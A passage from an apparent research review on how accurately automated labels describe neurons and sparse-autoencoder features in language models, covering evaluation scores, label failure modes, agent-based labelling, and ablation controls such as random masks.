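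The table gives the percentage of labels that passed. "Best" means the highest score by any method, which was usually a combination. The best method for inputs was rarely the best for outputs.

| Units | Input test: ordinary label | Input test: best | Output test: ordinary label | Output test: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream features | 56.6 | 67.0 | 49.2 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP features | 50.4 | 56.6 | 35.1 | 49.9 |
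| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream features | 30.3 | 37.2 | 71.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP features | 56.4 | 65.8 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual-stream features | 44.4 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP features | 39.7 | 51.2 | 34.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 89.8 | 36.9 | 45.8 |

The output scores look better than they are, because a third of useless labels will pass by luck. If the judge always chooses correctly when a label is informative and guesses when it isn't, the share of informative labels is

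(score − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

The 49.2% for Gemma's residual-stream features becomes about 24%, the 35.1% for its MLP features becomes 3%, and the 36.9% for the Llama neurons becomes 5%. An ordinary label for an MLP unit in these two models therefore barely helped the judge recognise what the unit does.

Inaccurate labels don't explain all of these failures. Even the best method reached only 45.8% on the Llama neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which would make their units harder to steer. When steering a unit has hardly any visible effect, no label can pass. The gap between the ordinary label and the best one is a fairer measure of what labels leave out. For Gemma's residual-stream features, that gap was nearly 18 points.

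Llama's residual-stream features had the opposite problem. Only 30.3% of their ordinary labels passed the input test, but 71.8% passed the output test, or about 58% after allowing for luck. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that output methods beat ordinary labels on the output test for every model and type of unit, but their figures are mixed. On these Llama features, TokenChange was level with ordinary labels at 72.0%, and VocabProj was behind at 64.2%. On GPT-2's residual-stream features, ordinary labels were slightly ahead of both, though by less than the margin of error. Ordinary labels can therefore describe outputs quite well for some units, but anyone relying on this for a new model would have to test it there.

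The 85.6% for neurons on the input test is also hard to compare with the figures for features. Neurons nearly always have some activation, so even a meaningless label would pass about half the time, because its five sentences would average higher than the other five by chance. An SAE feature is usually at exactly zero on both sets, and a tie counts as a failure, so a meaningless label would almost never pass.

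Choosing labels by simulation score made little difference on the output test. For the Llama neurons, the researchers compared ordinary labels with Transluce's published ones, which had the best simulation scores among many candidates. Transluce's labels did better on the input test, at 89.8% against 85.6%. On the output test they reached 39.0% against 36.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

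Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy, so they also had six graduate students rate labels for 100 Gemma features. The students agreed that ordinary labels were better for inputs, VocabProj labels for outputs, and combined labels for both. However, VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs in the students' ratings than in the automated test.

### When both labels are right

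All the labels in the hand comparison of 100 Gemma features had passed both tests, yet 13% of the pairs had no clear relation. Someone who read only one label from such a pair would have a correct description of one side of the feature and no hint of the other. The share could well be different among ordinary, untested labels.

Another 23% of the pairs were complementary. For example, one feature's input label was about political events and milestones, and its output label was about days, weeks and months, so the feature presumably helps the model write the date of an event. In a further 23%, the output label was more general than the input label, so an engineer who steered such a feature would get a broader effect than the input label suggests.

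The figure of 41% for similar pairs may be slightly too high. *From Input to Output* (2026), which describes an agent that labels both the input and output sides of a feature, found that in early layers VocabProj often just repeats the tokens that activate the feature. When it does, two matching labels may both describe the feature's inputs.

The researchers combined methods in two ways. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once usually worked better for inputs, and joining the finished labels together worked better for outputs. For Gemma's MLP features, the joined labels scored 49.9% on outputs but only 31.6% on inputs, well below the ordinary label's 50.4%. This is probably because some of the test sentences came from the half of the label about outputs, which may be unrelated to what activates the feature. Labels from the raw evidence scored 55.7% on inputs and 48.7% on outputs,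 only slightly below the joined labels on outputs. About half of them still failed each test.

### Four ways to fail

A label that fails a test could be too broad, too narrow, or right about only one of several things the unit responds to. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces four measures to tell these cases apart.

Clarity measures whether someone could use the label to produce texts that activate the unit. A language model writes texts to fit the label, and the researchers compare their activations with those of ordinary texts. If P is the share of pairs in which the text written from the label has the higher activation, then

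clarity = |2P − 1|

A label that does no better than a coin toss scores 0, and one that wins every pair scores 1, so a score of 0.57 means winning about 78% of the pairs.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on existing texts. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, and the researchers drop the texts it rates as partial. A high score means that texts about the concept usually activate the unit more than other texts do.

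Purity measures whether the unit's strong activations are reserved for the concept. The researchers sort the rated texts by activation and calculate the average precision:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of texts above the threshold j that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of the concept's texts that lie above it. These are precision and recall as usually defined for a monitor, but Huang and colleagues swap the two terms. If only two texts express the concept, and they rank first and third, purity is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Like the share of true alerts, purity depends on the mixture of texts, which was chosen to include many that activated the unit strongly.

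Faithfulness measures outputs. The subject model continues 50 ordinary texts while the experimenter multiplies the unit's activation by factors from −50 to 50, and a language model judges whether each continuation expresses the concept. If R₀ is the share that do when the unit is at zero, and R is the highest share at any setting, then

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

If the concept appears in 4% of continuations when the unit is set to zero and in 20% at the most effective setting, faithfulness is 0.16/0.96, or about 0.17.

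Puri and colleagues applied these measures to random samples of about 1,000 units from single layers. The results below are for two SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, one with about 16,000 features and the other with about 65,000. The labels came from Neuronpedia and from the researchers' own pipeline, which also used activating texts.

| Units | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
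|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Own pipeline | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Features, smaller SAE | Own pipeline | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Features, larger SAE | Own pipeline | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Features, smaller SAE | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Features, larger SAE | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Labels for SAE features mostly failed on clarity because they were in the right area but too broad. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". Another label mentioned the token "self" in program code, but the feature was active on only some uses of it. A team that built a monitor from such a label would expect it to catch far more than it would.

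This got worse with the larger SAE because, according to Puri and colleagues, it divides concepts more finely. A slightly inaccurate label might still activate a feature in a small SAE but miss its narrower counterpart in a large one. So a feature whose label fails here may still be coherent, but hard to describe in a few words.

Labels for neurons did better on clarity but worse on purity, because neurons tend to respond to several things. Layer 12 of Gemma had the lowest purity of the four layers tested, at 0.43, and when the researchers inspected 50 neurons by hand, they found many that responded to more than one thing. A neuron's label could therefore be usable for producing examples and still lead to a monitor with many false alerts.

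One of the Transluce labels for Llama neurons had a good simulation score, 0.77, but a purity close to zero. The label was about names such as "Bryson" and "Bryony". Such names did activate the neuron, but so did the word "is" in certain contexts and some patterns in program code. The problem extended beyond this label. When Puri and colleagues kept only the 10% of labels with the best simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness improved slightly, but purity got worse.

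Other labels were wrong because the explainer was never shown the right texts. The researchers had removed line breaks from their data, so their pipeline labeled a feature that responds to new lines "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". Neuronpedia's label for the same feature, "function definitions in a programming context", was also wrong, even though its data included line breaks.

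### Better labels, same effects

Faithfulness was low in every case and almost zero for neurons. Puri and colleagues tested it only on labels that had already scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness, so bad input labels can't be the main reason for the low scores.

Making the labels clearer did not make them more faithful either. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o as the explainer raised clarity for the smaller SAE from 0.58 to 0.61 and purity from 0.70 to 0.73, but faithfulness stayed at 0.17. Showing the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Only using a different kind of evidence clearly helped. Labels made from the ten words that a feature promotes most directly, much as in VocabProj, scored lower on clarity than ordinary labels but higher on faithfulness, at 0.29 versus 0.21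 in the same comparison.

The result of 0.01 for neurons does not prove that their labels are all wrong about outputs. One neuron is a small part of a model, and multiplying an activation close to zero has little effect, even by a factor of 50. The measure also misses neurons that suppress a concept, because it counts only increases, and most concepts are too rare in the continuations for a decrease to show. Another reason for caution is that language models rated the texts. GPT-4o-mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o for 89% of texts, but for only 45% of those that GPT-4o had rated as partly expressing the concept.

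### From small models to large ones

The strongest shared finding of the three studies is that the scores are a weak test of the labels. Labels that score well in simulation can be half wrong, and choosing the highest-scoring labels did little or nothing to improve accuracy about outputs in any experiment that tested this. In all three studies, neuron labels written from activating texts also gave very little information about the neurons' effects. Results for SAE features varied more, with some sets of labels close to chance on outputs and one set well above it.

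All of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The explainers, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, are generations behind current models. Huang and colleagues warn against extending their results directly to newer architectures, and the share of cases missed by labels written today may well differ from 36%. But the ten-text calculation holds for a subject model of any size, and a better explainer that reads the same activating texts still gets no information about outputs. Newer work has changed the labels but kept the tests. *SAEExplainer* uses the same input and output tests as Gur-Arieh and colleagues. *From Input to Output* measures a feature's effects only in contexts where it is already active, which is closer to what the feature does in ordinary use.

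The error rate could rise or fall with size. If larger SAEs are harder to label, explanations may be wrong more often for the largest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 500 times as many features as the larger SAE in the Gemma comparison. But a larger model also has more concepts to divide among the features, so the features needn't be narrower.

Templeton and colleagues offer some evidence from Claude itself. Claude 3 Opus wrote labels and predicted activations from them, and by this measure random SAE features were significantly easier to interpret than random neurons. The features' activations were also more specific. That fits the higher purity of features in Gemma, and it suggests that the GPT-2 neuron results overstate how often explanations are wrong about the inputs of features in a large model. For 82% of the features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation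 above 0.3 with the feature, so we can't assume that an error rate for one kind of unit applies to the other. The comparison covered only activations, however, so it doesn't show whether the better labels also described effects better.

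## Why do explanations go wrong, and do newer methods fix it?

Weak explainers are not the main reason for bad labels. When Puri and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o, the labels became only slightly clearer. Even a perfect explainer can describe only the texts it reads, and some units may have no description that is both short and accurate. Bad labels can then go undetected because the test meant to catch them is too easy.

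Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted labelling errors by hand. They ran Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library, on the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer, and compared each label with a description they wrote themselves. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described a feature's inputs when the feature seemed to be more about predicting the next token. Three were unclear or far too long, and two were false, including "short substrings" for a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u". The 38% failure rate reflects strict grading, since a label failed if it broke any one of five criteria, including brevity. One failed because it used 89 words to list weekdays and time ranges, when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough.

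### Only the strongest activations

Most pipelines show the explainer the texts that activate a unit most strongly. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that these texts often suggest a clean, obvious pattern, while the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, look different and are much noisier. A label can therefore fairly summarize the texts in the prompt but describe only a small part of what activates the unit.

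The weaker activations can be related to the strong ones. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated to ships, but the next word was often "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. A monitor on this neuron would detect something close to "the Titanic" at a high threshold and something like "travel and machinery of the period" at a low one, so whether the label is accurate enough depends partly on the threshold the engineer sets.

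The top texts also depend on the collection that the pipeline searches. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations change with the dataset. For example, the top texts for the GPT-2 neuron that responds to certain things after "on" would probably be full of weekdays in a collection of diaries, and full of mentions of Facebook and Google in a collection of marketing advice. An explainer could summarise either set correctly, but neither label would be much use for predicting activations in the other collection. A team that labels units on web text and then uses the labels to monitor a coding assistant runs this risk.

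Processing a label after it is written can take it further from the evidence. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used Transluce's system to study how a model handles moral questions. In that system, GPT-4o-mini shortens each neuron's label, an algorithm groups labels with similar wording, and GPT-4o-mini writes a new phrase for each group. The original labels summarize each neuron's strongest activations, so the new phrase is a summary of shortened summaries. The researchers did not verify the labels on their moral prompts, and they used them only to sort the activity they measured, not as evidence that any neuron reasons about morality. People using a dashboard that showed only the group names would not see these limits.

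### Too broad, or only half the story

Many descriptions can fit the same twenty texts that activate a feature, and the explainer tends to pick a familiar one. *SAEExplainer* gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. Its label on Neuronpedia was about third-person singular verbs. The label fits the activating texts because "Hates" is such a verb, but sentences with other third-person singular verbs did not activate the feature. Another feature had a label about web development instructions, but it responds specifically to Dart, a programming language, and stayed at zero on all the texts the researchers generated from the label.

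Random texts seldom expose mistakes like these. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore searched for non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones, and found that these falsified labels more effectively. They also argued that existing labels tend to be too broad and don't allow for a feature having several meanings. Their method builds each explanation from separate components, so that it can include more than one meaning, and repeatedly revises it using a tree search over alternatives. This improved the quality of the explanations.

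A unit with a good score can still have more than one meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet has an automated score of 0.93. Another neuron, which responds to both web styling and conversation, scored 0.64, so mixing meanings doesn't reliably lower the score. The method split each neuron into 24 subunits, some of which showed a clearer pattern, such as sports results or cell biology. This makes the neuron easier to inspect, but an engineer then has to label 24 subunits instead of one neuron.

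Broad labels can still be useful for rough sorting. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) grouped features by their activations into three categories, for agency, events and the world of a story. Classifiers that read only the features' Neuronpedia labels predicted these categories better than chance, although the labels came from different datasets. This is reassuring for someone collecting features to examine, but a monitor or a mask needs more precise labels.

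### Features with gaps

Sometimes the label is reasonable and the feature is at fault. Suppose that a model represents "explosives" with a direction e and "dynamite" with a direction d, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Dynamite is an explosive, so a text about it produces e + d. An SAE with one feature for each direction can reproduce this sum exactly, with both features at 1:

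e + d = 1 × e + 1 × d, with total activation 2

But the SAE can also learn a dynamite feature that already includes the direction for explosives:

e + d = √2 × (e + d)/√2, with total activation √2 ≈ 1.41

Both versions reconstruct the text equally well, but training penalises total activation, so it favours the second. There, the "explosives" feature is active on grenades and Semtex but stays at zero on dynamite, because the more specific feature activates instead.

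Chanin and colleagues described this effect, known as absorption, in 2024. It is hard to notice from labels because all the texts that activate the general feature are about explosives. The explainer therefore writes "explosives", and a tester would have to think of trying dynamite to find the gap. A careful explainer that found it could write "explosives other than dynamite", which would warn the engineer but wouldn't make the feature detect dynamite. In practice, the engineer can fix a monitor by including the specific features as well, but needs to know which of them have absorbed part of the general one.

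### Scores that miss the error

A team can't rely on automated scores to catch these mistakes and throw out the bad labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared SAE features from ordinary language models with features from models with random weights, which had never learned anything, and found similar automated scores for both.

The labels could still be correct. A model with random weights gives each word its own vector, so an SAE could find a feature for the word "stop" and an explainer could correctly describe the inputs that activate it. A high score for that label would be justified, but the model has no skills for the feature to contribute to. A high score on a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the feature plays a part in anything the model has learned, which is what someone choosing units for a mask wants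 to know.

Other errors go undetected because the test checks only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* constructed 80 artificial features, each with a known rule for what activates it strongly, moderately or not at all. Every feature got a correct label and a false one that swapped "strongly" and "moderately". Yes-or-no tests and tests similar to fuzzing ranked the correct label strictly higher for at most 22 of the 80 features, because the two labels don't differ on whether a feature is active. A method that sorted activations into levels ranked the correct label higher for 67, and one called DAME did so for all 80.

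The swap would ruin a monitor whose threshold lies between the moderate and the strong activations, because the monitor would raise alerts on exactly the texts that the label describes as weaker cases. Oikarinen and colleagues had proposed sanity checks for explanation scores in 2025, and many commonly used scores failed those too.

### Agents that experiment on neurons

Newer explainers try to make up for the limited evidence by collecting more. In *SAGE* (2025), for instance, an agent proposes several explanations for a feature, tests each on the SAE and revises them based on the results. The agent can keep more than one explanation if the feature responds to several patterns.

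The most impressive results for agent-written labels come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token through a few of its many specialised blocks, called experts. Their research agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers also traced which other parts of the model drive a neuron and which use its output. By this measure, most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

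In the first test of the descriptions, a judge model read a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would activate. It was right 95% of the time when the non-activating passages were random text, which makes the test easy, as it did for the older scores. For example, one neuron in the study responds to Colorado and has a rare second role related to tornadoes. A random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado, any other American state or a tornado, so the judge would do about equally well with the label "Colorado" or "places in the western United States". The test therefore doesn't show which label better marks the boundary between text that activates the neuron and text that doesn't. This matters for a monitor because its false alarms come mostly from texts near that boundary.

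The second test is more demanding. The researchers ablated a neuron and measured the damage to the model's predictions. The judge then simulated the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, and the researchers measured how much of the damage the simulated values undid:

recovery = damage undone by the simulated activations / most damage that could be undone

The result was 73%, so if ablating a neuron did 10 units of damage and the best replacement could undo 8 of them, the simulation would undo about 5.8. A simulation can't do this well just by knowing the general subject, because it has to put roughly the right values on the right tokens. Mistakes also count for more where the neuron matters more. Like OpenAI's ablation score, though, the test doesn't show whether a description is right about the neuron's effects.

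The 73% also applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this restriction with another experiment. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero on every token, the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If that is true in general, the complaint that labels describe only the strongest activations is much less serious.

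A description of only the top few percent of activations may leave out much of what a model relies on. inneratom-ai measured what share of its neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% and the largest 21.5%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 12% when the count included a shared expert that processes every token, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. Such a description would therefore leave out more in the Gemma models than in Qwen. An average over ordinary text can also hide a large effect on a rare kind of text.

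A model used the neuron descriptions from Goodfire's agents to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. By contrast, texts written from the web-development label didn't activate its feature at all. An engineer can be fairly confident that a description that passes this test identifies something the neuron responds to, though not everything it responds to.

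How far the results generalise depends on the texts used to get them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked what these texts were and suggested harder ones: jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, tokens that make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose rules a model has to work out from the prompt. Safety controls have to work on several of these, but ordinary text collections contain few of them. The post also proposes a useful baseline check of whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

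### An agent, a pipeline and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent and compared its labels with those from Delphi and from experienced human researchers. The agent could examine activations of every strength, steer the model, and write texts designed to break its own hypothesis. In one case it wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate a feature. It wasn't, and the agent concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence. In another case, Delphi had labeled a feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds to words about television.

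Over 27 features, though, the agent scored no better than the pipeline, and the experts did worst. The figures are percentages.

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

The researchers' summary gives 82%, 84% and 58%, but the last number is the experts' detection score, not their average. They take the result as weak evidence that the features are the limiting factor. Many features may have no clean one-sentence description for any explainer to write. In support of this, scores were higher for features whose activation was concentrated on one token. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% when a single token accounted for at least half of a feature's total activation, compared with 76.7% when no token accounted for more than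 a tenth, though each group had only five features.

The experts' labels suggest that the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, may be at fault instead. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label added that the feature also responds to "thus far" and to the "to" in "to date", and it scored 59%. Another expert label, about grammatical words in unusual uses, did well in manual tests but scored 30.5%, which is worse than guessing. The qualifications apparently confused the scorer. If a more complete label can score almost 40 points lower, a limit on the scores is weak evidence of a limit on how well the features can be explained. Testing this would require writing new texts from each label and measuring the activations directly, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2.

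The agent also adapted to the score. In one run it tried rephrasing a label 45 times, which gained about two points, and didn't investigate the feature any further. It rarely used its steering tool, because knowing a feature's effects doesn't help with detection or fuzzing. Yet about 15% of the features were mainly about the next token, and all the automated methods described them wrongly. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi, as one would expect if all of them were mostly learning to score well.

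The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times what Paulo and colleagues paid for an ordinary label. Using it to label the 12 million features that were active in the sample from Claude 3 Sonnet would cost between $4.7 million and $20 million, compared with $2,400 for ordinary labels. At this price, agents make sense for a shortlist of units that a safety control will depend on. They are more likely to be worth the price if the team judges their labels by something other than the usual scores.

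Results were worse in a small 2026 test on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. One labelling method read the five texts that activated each feature most, and the other read a second model's descriptions of the activations on such texts. A scorer then used the labels to pick out the texts ranked sixth to fifteenth for each feature from texts that activated other features. Both methods scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. Forty features are too few to tell whether the labels or the test caused the low scores. But the top five texts were probably too narrow a sample, since texts only slightly further down the ranking often had nothing to do with the label.

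### Labels from a feature's direction

Another approach does without example texts when it labels a feature. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to explain a feature from its direction alone, the vector d that the SAE uses to rebuild the model's activations. They add this vector to the model's internal state h while it reads a fixed prompt asking for an explanation:

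h′ = h + α × n × d/|d|

Here n is the average size of the model's own vectors at that point, and α, usually 0.2, sets the relative strength of the addition. The model's later layers then turn the result into a phrase. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 27B's phrases agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for less than 3% of features. Fine-tuning its later layers on 48,000 Neuronpedia labels raised agreement to 52% in one random sample of features and 56% in a sample with better labels. Agreement reached 80.5% among 200 features that come early in the SAE's ordering, which the SAE's training prioritises.

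Agreement was much lower for smaller models and for later layers. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because Neuronpedia's labels come from top-activating texts, and a model that reproduced them perfectly would reproduce their mistakes too. Meng and colleagues kept only labels that a judge model considered specific and well supported, which removed some of the mistakes but left test features that were easier to explain. They warn against treating the results as verified descriptions. Whatever the method, anyone who relies on a language model's labels assumes that the model is honest.

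Some of the disagreements seem to favour the new labels. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the feature's strongest activation was always on the word "forever", and the trained model wrote "forever". When the researchers added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", the model wrote "love of coffee". These are selected examples, but they suggest that the model had learned to interpret directions instead of memorising labels.

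It is less clear whether the method helps explain a feature's effects. Engineers steer the model by adding a feature's direction vector, so the direction carries information about outputs that a list of activating texts lacks. But the training labels describe inputs, so the system learns to translate the direction into a description of inputs. Training the same system on labels from steering experiments might make better use of the information about outputs.

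### One contribution from unrelated inputs

Shone and Dunlap started with neurons' outputs and found that they mix unrelated concepts much less than the inputs do. They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Although many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, each has only one output vector. Different inputs can change how much of that vector the neuron adds, or reverse it if the activation is negative, but they can't replace it with another.

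Their example is the neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel. An explainer given texts about both might reasonably label the neuron as mixing two subjects. The published label comes from Transluce's pipeline, which doesn't use what a neuron adds, so it's unsurprising that the label omits "John". Checking the output vector would have helped, but giving the explainer more texts might not have.

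To read that vector, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool from Anthropic that estimates which words an internal vector makes more likely. Unlike VocabProj, it accounts for the layers between the unit and the output. It does this by measuring how small changes at one layer alter the output and averaging the results over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions corrupt this average, and built a version of the J-lens that discards the worst positions and filters out spurious words. The 1% figure therefore depends on a readout that was still improving, and on what the researchers count as unrelated. The words "at once" also matter, because a neuron could contribute one concept when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative.

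The finding suggests that recording what a unit adds, as well as what activates it, would be an easy way to improve labels. Shone and Dunlap used both kinds of information to choose neurons for their safety experiments. But knowing what a neuron adds doesn't show whether the model depends on it. They also found that you usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so an engineer who switched off the "John" neuron might well find that the model still names the right author.

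## What does causal ablation show, what does it cost, and can it mislead?

To ablate the "John" neuron, an experimenter would switch it off and check whether the model still names the right author. This directly tests the claim about the neuron's effect on the output, which a label can't do. But the result depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the neuron's activation and what they compare the damage with. The rest of the model can also respond to the change in ways that hide what the neuron was doing.

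### Three ways to replace an activation

If a(x) is a unit's activation on prompt x, the three usual ablations replace it like this:

zero: a(x) → 0

mean: a(x) → the average of a over many texts

swap: a(x) → a(x′), the unit's activation on another prompt

Zero ablation shows how the model behaves when the unit adds nothing. Mean ablation keeps the unit's typical contribution and removes only its response to this prompt. For a neuron that adds nearly the same amount to every text, zero ablation could therefore do a lot of damage and mean ablation almost none. Swap ablation, which Cirillo and colleagues call interchange ablation, tests only what differs between the two prompts, such as the year in the GPT-2 experiment.

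### Random masks of the same size

Removing a few thousand neurons will damage a model whichever neurons they are. If the model is choosing between two answers, the damage may push it towards one of them, which is easy to mistake for an effect specific to the neurons removed.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, dealt with this by comparing every mask with 20 random ones. Models that accept speech as well as text heard or read a person's description of a picture and had to decide whether the speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. In the five models that did this reliably enough, the researchers set to zero the 0.5% of neurons whose frequency of activation differed most between the two groups (2,652 neurons in one model, Kimi-Audio). Each random mask had the same number of neurons in every layer as the real one.

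Zeroing the neurons that were more often active for healthy speakers changed 88% of Kimi-Audio's correct "healthy" answers to "impaired". The random masks changed 16% on average, so a mask that flipped one answer in six could have looked like a discovery if there had been no controls. To test whether a mask stands out, the researchers calculated

t = (x − ȳ) / (s × √(1 + 1/K))

where x is the effect of the real mask, and ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of the K random masks. On written transcripts alone, the same Kimi-Audio mask raised the average probability of "impaired" by 0.246. The random masks raised it by 0.036, with a standard deviation of 0.044. With K = 20, t is about 4.7, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

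Only seven of the 24 masks passed. The neurons in the other 17 also differed in activation between the two groups, but zeroing them had no clearly greater effect than zeroing random neurons. Zhao and colleagues then compared the eight strongest masks with random sets of neurons that were also about as active, and six of the eight still had a clearly greater effect.

Even a mask that passes is easy to over-interpret. For the four strongest masks, ablation mostly shifted all the recordings towards the same answer and largely kept their order from least to most impaired. Classifiers trained on the selected neurons' activations told the two groups apart much better than the models' own answers did, but classifiers trained on equally many random neurons did about as well. A few neurons strongly influenced the answer, but information about impairment was spread widely, so a monitor could read almost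 any large set of neurons. Changing the answer would require intervening on those particular few.

Random masks control for the number of neurons but not for the size of the change. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, controlled for size in image models. They replaced a block's output with its average, then repeated the experiment with the same change shuffled, which kept its size and location but made it unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real ablations lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled ones lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. In another image model, DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. So the damage from an ablation sometimes reflects what a component computes, and sometimes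 mostly how sensitive the model is to any disturbance at that point.

### When ablation and correlation disagree

The units that are active at the right times aren't necessarily the ones the model relies on. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of unit directly in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* They gave five models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, asked for either the name or the address, and looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The paper's "neurons" are single numbers in a head's output, not the MLP neurons discussed so far.

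They ranked the neurons in the most important heads by two formulas. The first measures how much zeroing a neuron lowers the log-probability of the correct answer, y:

ablation effect = average of [ log p(y | x) − log p(y | x, neuron set to 0) ]

If ablation halves the probability of the answer, the effect is log 2, or about 0.69. The second formula involves no intervention:

information gain = H(Y) − Σ P(b) × H(Y | b)

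Here Y is the type of prompt (a network question or an ordinary one), b is the band, out of eight, that the neuron's activation falls in, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the two types are equally common, H(Y) is one bit, and the gain ranges from zero, when the band reveals nothing about the type, to one bit, when it always reveals the type.

The table identifies each top neuron by its layer, head and position in the head's output. It also shows how well a detector built on the neuron ranked highest by ablation recognised network questions. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random network question above a random other prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new data came from a different collection of internet records and from trivia questions.

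| Model | Top by ablation | Top by information gain | Agreement | AUC, original data | AUC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15, 1, 0 | 15, 1, 0 | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29, 12, 82 | 29, 12, 27 | Same head only | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23, 15, 8 | 19, 4, 1 | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32, 2, 141 | 32, 2, 7 | Same head only | 1.000 | 0.866 |
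| Gemma-4-E2B | 30, 0, 183 | 30, 0, 48 | Same head only | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one model. In Qwen3-8B, the neuron with the largest ablation effect was a worse detector than the average random neuron, which had an AUC of 0.728. Causal importance also did not guarantee that a detector would work on new data. Three of the five single-neuron detectors did worse than guessing on the new data, although detectors that used all the selected heads scored at least 0.971.

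The comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. The ablation covered every token of the prompt, while information gain used only the last one. One formula also concerns the correct answer and the other the type of question. And if several neurons carry nearly the same signal, small differences will determine which ranks first. In the GPT-2 swapping experiments, groups of neurons chosen by correlation did have large effects. Correlation may be good enough for finding the right region of a model, but not for identifying the specific neuron that matters.

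### Forty-six million runs

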